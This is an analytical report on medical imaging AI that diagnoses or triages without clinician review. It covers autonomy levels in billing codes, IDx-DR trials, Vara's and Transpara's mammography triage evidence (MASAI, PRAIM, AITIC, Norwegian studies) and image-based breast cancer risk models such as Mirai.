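# Medical imaging systems that diagnose and treat without clinician review: requirements, failures and accountability

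## What an automated path from image to treatment consists of

Medical imaging produces pictures of the inside of the body, or of surfaces such as the retina, which doctors use to find disease and plan treatment. Companies have sold software that analyses these pictures since the 1990s. Most of the medical AI that regulators have examined is for radiology, the specialty that interprets them. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) summarises a count of 1,430 entries, dated 1995 to 2025, on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s public list of AI-enabled devices. The FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 76.5% of them.

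In most hospitals, a doctor still reviews the output of imaging software before a patient is treated. In an automated path from image to treatment, software would read the image, estimate whether the person has a disease or is likely to develop one, decide what to do and start any treatment. Clinicians might design the system, audit it and take over patients it refers back to them, but none would review an individual case before the system acted.

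### From invitation to follow-up

Breast cancer screening is a convenient example because it contains every step of the path. The first step, choosing whom to examine, comes before any image is taken. A screening programme invites women within an age band every two or three years, without a clinician considering each woman individually. (A patient with a lump instead sees a doctor, who examines her and requests the scan.) This step is therefore already close to automatic, though the rule is simple enough for anyone to check. A risk model that invited some women more often than others would be much harder to check.

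Next, a radiographer positions the breast, takes the image and checks that it is usable, repeating the exposure if the woman moved or some tissue fell outside the frame. This step matters even more when software reads the image than when a person does, because a program without a quality check will return a score even if the image is bad.

The next step is scoring the image. A radiologist compares the mammogram with the woman's earlier ones and forms an opinion, usually expressed as one of a few categories, whereas software returns a number. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays and give its likelihood as a score, for instance from 0 to 100. Scores that look alike can mean different things, because one may express the chance that cancer is present today and another the chance that it will appear some years from now. The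 FDA authorised a product of the latter kind, Clairity's Allix5, in May 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the agency's public information describes it as not intended to diagnose or detect cancer or to inform its treatment. That excludes going straight from risk score to treatment, as a fully automated path might.

A score leads to action only once it is compared with a threshold, called the operating point. In breast screening, a woman whose score is above the threshold gets a letter recalling her for more tests, and a woman whose score is below it gets a letter telling her that all is well. Radiologists make this decision case by case, and in European programmes two of them read each mammogram, which is called double reading. With software, whoever sets the operating point makes much of the decision before any woman is screened.

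Confirmation uses evidence from outside the screening image. A radiologist takes further views or an ultrasound scan and, if the suspicion remains, uses a needle to take a tissue sample, which a pathologist examines. For tuberculosis, confirmation comes from a laboratory test, often of sputum.

If the sample shows cancer, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists usually meet to recommend a treatment. One of them discusses it with the patient and asks for her consent, then a surgeon operates or an oncologist prescribes. Much of what they consider isn't in the image, such as her other illnesses, the drugs she already takes and what she wants.

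The last step is follow-up, in which clinicians check whether the treatment worked and what harm it did, and track people whose findings need another scan. Much of this already goes wrong when humans are in charge. Qure.ai (2026), in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances*, claims that US clinicians identify more than 1.6 million lung nodules a year and that up to half never receive the follow-up that guidelines recommend. This is a vendor's figure, since Qure.ai sells software for tracking such patients, but an accurate reading is of little use if nobody acts on it.

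Combining the best available program for each step may not produce the best automated path. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, cites a Stanford experiment in which researchers built a diagnostic system from the top-performing AI agent for each subtask. It reached 67.7% accuracy, while a system of individually weaker agents that worked together better reached 77.4%. A developer would therefore have to test the whole path, even if every part had already passed its own test.

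### Assistive and autonomous software

Software is assistive when a clinician considers its output before making the decision, and autonomous when its output takes effect on a patient without a clinician reviewing that case. Natoe AI (2026), a US company that sells remote reading, uses assistive software that drafts radiology reports, and a radiologist reviews, finishes and signs every one. Brown and Yamoah (2026) draw the same distinction in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*. They call a diagnostic system autonomous if it analyses a patient's data without real-time input from a clinician and produces an output that people can act on without mandatory human review. They also describe systems that become autonomous in practice because staff under work pressure act on the output without reviewing it.

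Not everyone uses the word this way. Vara, a Berlin company that makes mammography software, remarks that people across radiology use "autonomous" loosely. The most detailed scheme is the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of US medical billing codes and which the association's coding panel revised in May 2026. It has three autonomous levels:

- At Level I the software recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific intervention, and a clinician has to accept or reject it.
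- At Level II the software has an action pending, and a clinician gets a reasonable opportunity, such as an alert, to stop it.
- At Level III the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a clinician chooses to intervene. Clinicians still oversee performance, typically over many interventions.

A Level I product thus counts as autonomous for billing although a clinician still makes the decision. At Level II, a review takes place only if the clinician reads the alert and thinks about the patient, which doesn't happen when the alert arrives among a hundred others and nobody opens it. Only Level III removes case-by-case review by design. These labels are tied to payment. According to the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, one AI-classified billing code existed in 2021, and the panel has since accepted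 43 codes classified under the scheme, in fields that include ophthalmology and insulin dosing.

### Counting the errors

Some small arithmetic shows why it matters where on the path the clinician disappears. Take 10,000 women who attend screening and suppose that 50 of them have breast cancer. (The figures are invented for ease of calculation.)

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. At a sensitivity of 80%, the reading catches 40 of the 50 cancers and misses 10. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. At a specificity of 96%, 9,552 of the 9,950 healthy women get the all-clear, and the other 398 get an unnecessary recall letter.

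So the programme recalls 438 women, of whom 40 have cancer. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are true cases, is about 9%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 10 of the 10,000 women had cancer instead of 50, a reader with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 8 of them and raise about 400 false alarms, for a PPV of 2%.

Some of the 10 missed cancers will become noticeable as lumps before the next screening invitation. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer. Programmes learn about many of their misses from interval cancers, often a year or more after the image was taken. Some interval cancers are not misses, because the tumour grew after the examination.

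Double reading adds to radiologists' work, since screening 10,000 women takes 20,000 readings. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports Vara's estimate that about 97% of screening images turn out normal. On that estimate, 19,400 of the 20,000 readings would be of normal images.

### Clearing, referring and treating

The most obvious use of autonomy is to let software report the clearly normal examinations and send all the others to human readers, which is called autonomous triage. In breast screening, the dangerous error is a missed cancer. The path ends when the woman receives a reassuring letter, so no later step can catch the mistake, and the letter gives her a reason to ignore a symptom. However, few of the cleared women have cancer, and a human reader would also have missed some of those tumours.

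Software that refers suspicious cases makes a different error, the false alarm. Confirming tests expose most false alarms within weeks, but they also cause worry, involve needles, and take up clinic time that other patients need. Referral software also clears everyone who scores below its threshold, unless a person reads the remaining images. Brown and Yamoah describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania and comparable settings, where health workers can use X-ray software with no trained reader on site. Someone with active tuberculosis who scores too low there may go home and infect others.

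If software sent all 438 recalled women straight to surgery, ten healthy women would have an operation for each one with cancer, and no later step could undo it. Biopsies are done to prevent this, and an automated path would need an equally good check in their place. A milder treatment would make each error less harmful but could also hide it. If a healthy woman takes a preventive drug and never develops cancer, her record looks the same as that of a woman whose cancer the drug prevented.

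*Beyond autonomy* ranks the uses similarly. It considers autonomy suitable for low-risk, high-volume classification, such as reporting normal chest X-rays, but not for high-stakes diagnostic and treatment decisions. Clearing a mammogram is low-risk on average because cancer is rare among the women screened, but a wrong all-clear can have grave consequences for a woman who has it.

### The position in late 2026

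Software may already close some cases alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that Vara has European certification to triage screening mammograms autonomously, though at least one radiologist still reads every examination that is not clearly normal. IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the photograph. For tuberculosis screening, the World Health Organization recommends three software programs in place of human readers, according to *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. Outside imaging, the FDA cleared diabetes software in December 2025 that carries out a clinician's treatment plan, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

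These pieces remain separate. A short search found no approved system that goes from an image to treatment without a clinician reviewing the case, though one may exist. For their review *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) screened 942 records from January 2022 to June 2026 on AI agents for medical imaging. They conclude that no current system fully achieves their top level of autonomy, at which software runs a whole clinical workflow and calls a human only for exceptions. Their description of that level covers checking image quality, diagnosis, reporting and scheduling the follow-up, but does not mention giving treatment.

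### The case for automation

The argument for removing clinicians begins with a shortage of them. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies the economics of radiology, projects that the US shortage of radiologists will last through 2055, according to Natoe AI, which has an interest in the projection. The institute's experts also found that the time from scan to report had more than doubled over a decade, which they took as a likely sign that the workforce had reached its maximum capacity (Radiology Business, 2026). Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) points out that the number of US radiologists has grown, even though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that software would soon replace them. Demand for scans has presumably grown faster.

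Poorer regions often have no one to read X-rays. Surveys in Africa and Asia cited in the Lunit comparison found that 40 to 79% of people with infectious tuberculosis do not report its classic symptoms, so health workers who rely on symptoms will miss them. X-rays find many more cases, provided that a person or software can read the images.

Even where radiologists are available, they may miss many cases. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* ran detection software on stored images of 93,319 patients from county and township facilities in Yichang, China, and compared the results with the radiologists' original reports. Of the 273 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the software flagged 229 and the radiologists flagged 70. However, the study was retrospective, so nobody's care depended on the software, and the 273 do not include patients whose tuberculosis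 went undiagnosed. The detection counts also do not show how many healthy people the software would have flagged for testing.

One could then argue that compulsory review can itself lead to deaths. If the rules require a radiologist to look at every image and the nearest radiologist is a day's drive away, the images wait or go unread, and some patients get sicker in the meantime. Pouyan Golshani, the radiologist who founded GigHz, makes the general point in the company's release that "delaying something useful has a cost, too."

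The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without the software. It is strong where nobody would otherwise read the images, although Brown and Yamoah add that patients in such programmes often do not learn that software judged their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. In a European breast screening programme, two radiologists would otherwise read the images. Automation there saves their time, and whether that helps patients depends on how they use that time. The argument is also mostly about reading images. A shortage of radiologists does not justify letting software choose the treatment. Justifying that would require evidence that too few people are able to treat patients and that software treats them well enough.

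### The NYC Health + Hospitals remark

On 25 March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." He said this would depend on hospitals taking on the regulatory challenge. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace radiologists with AI*, he described a system in which AI would read images first and radiologists would then check the abnormal ones, with "major savings" for hospitals. Although he spoke of replacing radiologists, this is a proposal for autonomous triage that leaves recall, confirmation and treatment to clinicians.

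Semafor reported the remark in April and credited Katz with the claim that AI is "better than human beings" at spotting breast cancer. Radiology Business, which quotes the panellists separately, attributes those words to David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network.

Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately lead to patient harm and death. Doctors Council (2026), which represents physicians in Katz's system, said that technology should strengthen professional expertise and never replace it. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists and the professional bodies for medical physicists and radiographers take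 a similar position in *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*. All of them have something at stake, as do hospital executives who want to spend less on wages.

The only number in the exchange was Lubarsky's statement that, for women not at high risk, a negative result from Westchester's AI is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. Most women in screening are healthy, so almost any negative result will be right. In the invented population above, clearing every woman without looking at her images would be wrong 50 times in 10,000. Reducing that to 3 would still be impressive, since it would mean catching about 94% of the cancers. Confirming that Westchester has done this would require knowing how common cancer is among its patients and whether anyone followed the cleared women for long enough to count the interval cancers.

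## Reading images without a clinician: systems in use and trial results

Software can read images alone in two ways. It can give every patient a result, either a referral to a specialist or a repeat test in a year, as the diabetic eye software IDx-DR does. Or it can perform autonomous triage, closing only the clearly normal examinations, as Vara's mammography software does. The choice affects how cautious a developer can be, and researchers have tested the two designs in very different ways.

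### A result for every patient

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, brings the examination to the primary care office, which these patients already visit.

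A member of the office staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. A quality program checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view, and the operator learns within seconds whether to retake the photographs. If several attempts fail, the software recommends eye drops to widen the pupils. Once the photographs are good enough, separate detectors look for typical signs of the disease, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs into one result for the patient.

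According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), that result is either "more than mild" retinopathy, with advice to refer the patient to an eye care professional, or negative, with advice to screen again in 12 months. The cut-off follows clinical guidelines, which recommend yearly checks for people with mild or no disease and a specialist's evaluation for anyone with more severe disease.

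The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through De Novo, its route for new types of device. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* described it as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. According to the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, physicians should still review the result and advise the patient about referral, and a patient for whom the software returns no result needs an immediate retest or a referral. The primary care doctor therefore sees the software's conclusion but usually has no opinion of her own about the retina to compare it with. An eye specialist examines referred patients before anyone treats them.

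The pivotal trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. After they had taken their pictures, a professional photographer took stereo photographs of the same eyes, covering more than twice the area, and scanned them to measure retinal thickness. Graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin assessed these images without knowing the software's result. This was a demanding comparison for the software, because the graders had much better images.

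Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. The researchers had deliberately recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes, and after they corrected for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%, so the true value could be below the target. The software returned a result for 96.1% of the people whom the reading centre could grade.

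Most of the 25 people IDx-DR missed did not have the most dangerous forms of the disease. It flagged all 16 with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which abnormal new vessels grow, and 37 of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight. Abràmoff and colleagues, whose affiliations include the company that made IDx-DR, cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same grading standard. They also report that an almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Sensitivity was about ten percentage points lower when novices took the pictures and the graders had better images.

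IDx-DR also looks for only one disease. It did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. A specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed these signs.

The share of patients who get a result depends heavily on the setting. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the software on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital and obtained a result for only 63.4%. Staff could not photograph 10.5% of the patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. The rules were stricter than in the American trial. No patient received eye drops, which 23.6% of the American participants had needed, and staff could not retake images that the software had rejected.

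Failures were more common among older patients. Those with a result were 46 years old on average, while those without one were over 60. Of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% did not yield a full set of images. A clinic that judged the software only by the patients it analysed would leave out many of the people most likely to need treatment.

The version in the German study graded the disease as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Compared with an ophthalmologist's examination, it overestimated the severity in 41.0% of analysable patients and underestimated it in 4.8%. Some of the patients whose severity was overestimated presumably had no disease and were graded mild, which would not lead to a referral in the American version. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimation the safer error, which is reasonable when the next step is an eye examination. But if a grade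 triggered treatment directly, overestimating severity in two out of five patients would be unacceptable.

Other companies have since entered the market. Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* reports AEYE Health's claim that its device gave a result for more than 99% of patients in its studies and had a sensitivity of 92% to 93%. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's figure of over 1,000 clinics with IDx-DR. There is less evidence that this software saves patients' sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most studies of AI in this field measure diagnostic accuracy and do not track patient outcomes.

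### Closing only the normal cases

Vara (2026) announced its certification for autonomous triage in organised breast screening on 2 September. The certificate is Class IIb, the second-highest risk class under the EU Medical Device Regulation.

Vara's software scores each image, uses the woman's earlier mammograms if available, and combines the results into one score between 0 and 1 for the examination. If that score is below the site's operating point, the software can report the examination as normal. A monitoring system can return a site to full human reading if performance drifts. Oxipit's ChestLink uses the same design for chest X-rays.

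Leaving doubtful cases to people makes it much easier to choose a safe cut-off. IDx-DR uses one cut-off both to clear patients and to refer them. Lowering it to miss fewer cases would send more people without significant disease to a specialist, and raising it to spare them would clear more people who have it. A triage program can use a very low cut-off, because the only direct downside is that radiologists have more images to read.

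Error rates among cleared patients differed widely between two studies. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 people with a negative result had more than mild disease, or about 430 in 10,000. In PRAIM, a large German study of Vara's software, radiologists found cancer in 1.7 of every 10,000 examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

Retinopathy is far more common among people with diabetes than breast cancer is among women at screening, and the IDx-DR trial had recruited extra people at high risk, so the difference does not mean that Vara's software is 250 times as accurate. The alternatives also differ, since many of IDx-DR's patients would otherwise have no eye examination that year, while Vara's software replaces double reading.

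### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, divides the uses of AI in double-reading programmes into three groups. Software can act as an independent second reader, annotate images for radiologists who make all the decisions, or triage examinations, assigning each to two human readers, one or none. Results for examinations read by one person do not automatically apply to those read by no one.

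MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, tested AI triage in which at least one radiologist read every examination, including those the software scored lowest for suspicion. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10.

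The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. AusDoc reported this in its headline as a 12% cut, but the confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

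AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading. That is about what the rule should produce. If one examination in ten scores 10, 100 women require 110 readings instead of 200. Leaving the low-scoring examinations entirely to software would reduce reading further, but MASAI did not test that. AJMC (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that their study does not support replacing health professionals, and notes that the trial covered only one screening round.

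### PRAIM: automatic clearing as a calculation

Vara describes PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for its certificate. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) reported the study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They analysed 461,818 women who attended 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023, after excluding 1,276 of the 463,094 participants because of cancellations or missing outcomes. The figure of 461,818 appears in the paper, although The Next Web claimed that it does not. Stefan Bunk, the second author, is a co-founder of Vara.

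PRAIM compared double reading with and without AI support. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer to report it. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alerted the radiologist, who could then change the assessment or reject the alert.

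The main weakness is that the radiologists chose when to use the AI. They could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before deciding. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because Vara's viewer initially could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, the AI group contained too many easy cases.

Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and changed their analysis to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. After this adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was 2.5% lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

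Without the adjustment, detection was only about 8% higher in the AI group, and recall was 16% higher instead of slightly lower. The researchers tested their method in several ways, including an analysis of a placebo intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect. I would still give these results less weight than those of a randomised trial of similar size.

The evidence on automatic clearing comes from a calculation made after the study. The software tagged 262,055 examinations (56.7% of the total) as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in the AI group if all women with tagged examinations had received an all-clear without a radiologist seeing their images. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall would have been 15.0% lower.

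The extra cancers come from the AI support that radiologists had when reading the other examinations. Clearing mammograms automatically cannot find more cancer, since an examination that nobody reads cannot lead to a diagnosis. Adding automatic clearing to AI-supported reading slightly reduces the gain in detection, from 17.6% to 16.7%, but lowers recall much further.

Across both groups, radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose examinations had the "normal" tag, and 45 of them had cancer. Clearing all the tagged examinations would therefore have spared about 67 women a false alarm for each cancer missed. Many people might accept that trade-off, but the 45 women would have received a false all-clear, and the women spared a recall would never know they had benefited.

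Radiologists also save less than 56.7% of their time, because normal examinations are quick to read. In the AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged examination and 67 seconds on each of the others. On these figures, the tagged examinations took about 46% of the reading time.

Vara's certificate therefore covers a mode of use that PRAIM only simulated, and The Next Web is right to object that the study tested a different one. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did before. Removing the tagged examinations would raise the share with cancer from about 6 to 14 per 1,000, and radiologists who see cancer more than twice as often may recall women more readily.

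### AITIC: two readings of the same mammogram

A Spanish trial called AITIC came closer to testing autonomous triage. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), published in Nature Medicine in March, reports on 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, applied two strategies in parallel to each mammogram. The first was standard double reading. In the second, examinations that the software rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

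In this paired design, each woman serves as her own comparison. This avoids PRAIM's main problem, which is that the groups of women being compared could differ in their risk of cancer.

The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recall rose by 14.8%. As in PRAIM, detection rose overall because AI support found more additional cancers than automatic clearing missed.

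The AI strategy failed the noninferiority test for recall, which according to the abstract "was not noninferior". A noninferiority trial sets a limit in advance on how much worse the new method may be, and succeeds if the results rule out anything beyond it. Allegretto's news article, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly reported that recall had achieved noninferiority, but the abstract is the better authority.

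Allegretto also reports recall rates of 4.8% without the AI strategy and 5.5% with it. For every 1,000 women, the AI strategy recalled about seven more and found one more cancer. The additional recalls found cancer at roughly the same rate as recalls in general. A programme with few staff for follow-up tests could still struggle with them, because extra work in the clinic would replace some of the work saved in reading.

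The results also depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of slices, both stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%. The tomosynthesis result is arguably more encouraging for automatic clearing, because the workload fell without more recalls.

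### How many examinations to clear

A programme that wants to use autonomous triage has to decide how many examinations to clear. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of running Transpara, a program made by ScreenPoint Medical, on 99,489 BreastScreen Norway examinations that two radiologists had already read. Of the women examined, 688 had a cancer that the radiologists detected and 195 had an interval cancer. The table shows what would have happened if the software had cleared every examination up to a given score. The paper discusses the first two cut-offs, and the other two are calculated from its counts.

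| Scores cleared | Share of examinations | Screen-detected cancers lost | Interval cancers among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) | 44 |
| 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 64 |
| 1–8 | 79.4% | 42 (6.1%) | 84 |
| 1–9 | 89.5% | 71 (10.3%) | 108 |

Raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 clears another 15,297 examinations and misses six more cancers, or about one for every 2,550 additional examinations cleared. Clearing examinations with a score of 8 as well misses about one cancer for every 405. This further step would save more readings for a programme short of radiologists, but it would miss about six times as many cancers for each additional reading saved.

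A later study of tomosynthesis in Norway, also retrospective, found a similar trade-off. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that triage in that study could have reduced human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

The last column of the table shows how much the error rate depends on whether interval cancers are counted. Human reading had not caught these cancers either, so automatic clearing would not have added them, but they still affect how safe an all-clear is. At a cut-off of 5, the cleared group contained 2.7 screen-detected cancers per 10,000 examinations, or 10.7 cancers per 10,000 with interval cancers included. PRAIM's rate of 1.7 per 10,000 leaves out interval cancers. David Lubarsky's figure of about 3 in 10,000 for Westchester would be plausible if it also leaves them out, but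 remarkably low if it includes them.

Newer software may miss fewer of the cancers that radiologists find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on 117,709 examinations. Both gave a score of 7 or less to about 68% of them. With version 1.7, this low-scoring group included 32 screen-detected cancers and 61 interval cancers; with version 2.1, it included 10 and 67. The update brought the software closer to the radiologists' judgement but made it no better at finding the cancers they had missed. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, was 99.9% for both versions, so it barely reflects the change.

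The same cut-off can also work differently at two hospitals. In the Norwegian study, 94.8% of screen-detected cancers in Stavanger received the highest score, against 85.6% in Bergen, even though both centres used machines from the same manufacturer. Results for one product are also weak evidence of how another will perform. AITIC and the first Norwegian study used version 1.7 of Transpara, and so did MASAI, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Vara's software is a different program, and the relevant evidence for it is PRAIM.

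### When nobody reads the cleared images

Radiologists read every mammogram in MASAI, PRAIM, AITIC and the Norwegian study, including any that software had cleared.

This protected the participants but limits what the results can show. Suppose the software in AITIC rated a woman with cancer as low-risk, and the standard double reading found the cancer. The trial correctly counts this as a miss for the AI strategy, but the woman can then begin treatment, so nobody learns how the miss would have affected her. She might have found a lump six months later, or the next screening might have detected a small tumour with little harm done. The cancer might also never have caused symptoms.

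Following the women in AITIC for longer would reveal cancers that both strategies missed, which would help in judging how reliable an all-clear is. It could not show whether one strategy leads to fewer deaths, because the same women went through both. For PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine interval cancers after two to three years, but those results will also be limited, because radiologists had read the tagged mammograms.

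The direct test would be a randomised trial in which software alone cleared the low-risk examinations in one group, but it would have to be very large. The 45 cancers in PRAIM's tagged examinations amount to about 0.1 per 1,000 women screened. Even if all of them had become interval cancers, adding them would raise the interval cancer rate in MASAI's control group by less than 6%. MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, could only rule out an increase of 20%. Precision improves with the square root of the number of participants, so ruling out a 6% increase would take well over a million women. A difference in deaths would be even harder to detect.

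An effect that takes a million women to detect is small for any one of them, which may be reassuring. But the estimate of 0.1 per 1,000 comes from one product at sites where radiologists still read every image. A faulty update or a badly chosen operating point could make the effect much larger, and without human readers the programme might not detect the problem until interval cancers appeared.

Large screening programmes could provide enough examinations to study automatic clearing. Vara claims that its software is used for more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, although The Next Web found a lower figure on the company's website. If some sites began clearing examinations automatically before others, cancer registries could compare interval cancers between the two groups over the following two years. Certification alone does not permit automatic clearing, because any rollout has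 to follow national guidelines. Eisemann and colleagues report that a binding guideline requires double reading in the German programme, and according to The Next Web, Vara does not expect any programme to switch immediately.

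## Risk models trained on past records and individual risk factors

IDx-DR and Vara's mammography software are designed to detect existing disease, whereas a risk model estimates how likely a person is to develop a disease in the coming years. An automated pathway has to distinguish between the two because an existing tumour calls for a biopsy, while a raised risk of having one four years from now calls for an extra scan, a preventive drug or perhaps just an earlier screening invitation.

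### Cancer now and cancer later

Older risk models for breast cancer, such as Gail and Tyrer–Cuzick, do not use images. They combine facts such as a woman's age, her age at her first period, her earlier biopsies and any relatives with the disease. Newer models use the mammogram, where the best-known sign of risk is breast density, the share of glandular and fibrous tissue in the breast. Dense tissue makes cancer more likely and also hides tumours, because both look white on a mammogram.

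Some apparent predictions of cancer are late detections. A mammogram that radiologists called normal may contain a faint trace of a tumour, and a model trained on such images and the later diagnoses will learn to recognise the trace. It then assigns a high future risk to a woman who already has cancer.

In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026) ran two detection programs and two risk models on 20,187 screening examinations of 7,430 Swedish women to measure how far detection and risk prediction overlap. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for each program and model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen examination followed by cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one that was not, and guessing would give 0.5.

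| Program | Built for | Any cancer diagnosed within about two years | Interval cancers only | Cancers diagnosed after a later screening round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara Detection | Detection | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| RSNA Detection (winner of a 2023 competition) | Detection | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Transpara Risk | Risk | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mirai | Risk | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Every program was less accurate at predicting cancers further in the future. Another image model, in *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, had an AUC of 0.90 for one-year risk and about 0.8 for longer periods. Cancers diagnosed within the first year are the most likely to be already visible on the mammogram.

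Mirai was no better than Transpara's detection program at picking out interval cancers. One likely reason is that Mirai's developers trained it on all screening examinations, including those with visible tumours. Transpara Risk, which ScreenPoint Medical trained only on examinations that radiologists had read as negative, did better. With the cut-off set to flag one healthy woman in ten for an MRI scan, it still flagged only 108 of the 217 interval cancers. Breast density alone flagged about a fifth of them.

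A hospital that prescribes a preventive drug because of a high Mirai score might therefore give it to a woman who already has a tumour. A person or another program has to rule out existing cancer first.

### How Mirai works

Adam Yala and colleagues published Mirai in 2021. According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, they trained it on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Its four parts run in order.

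The image encoder, a neural network, turns each of the four standard pictures (two of each breast) into a list of numbers. An aggregator combines the four lists into one description of the examination, which in principle lets the model compare the left and right breasts.

The third part of Mirai deals with risk factors such as age and family history, which the model learns during training to estimate from the images. Hospitals can enter the actual values, and Mirai uses its own estimates for any that are missing. This makes the model easy to run, but the estimates come from the same images as the rest of the prediction, so they add no new information. An image is decent evidence of a woman's age, because breast tissue changes with age, but very weak evidence of whether her sister had cancer.

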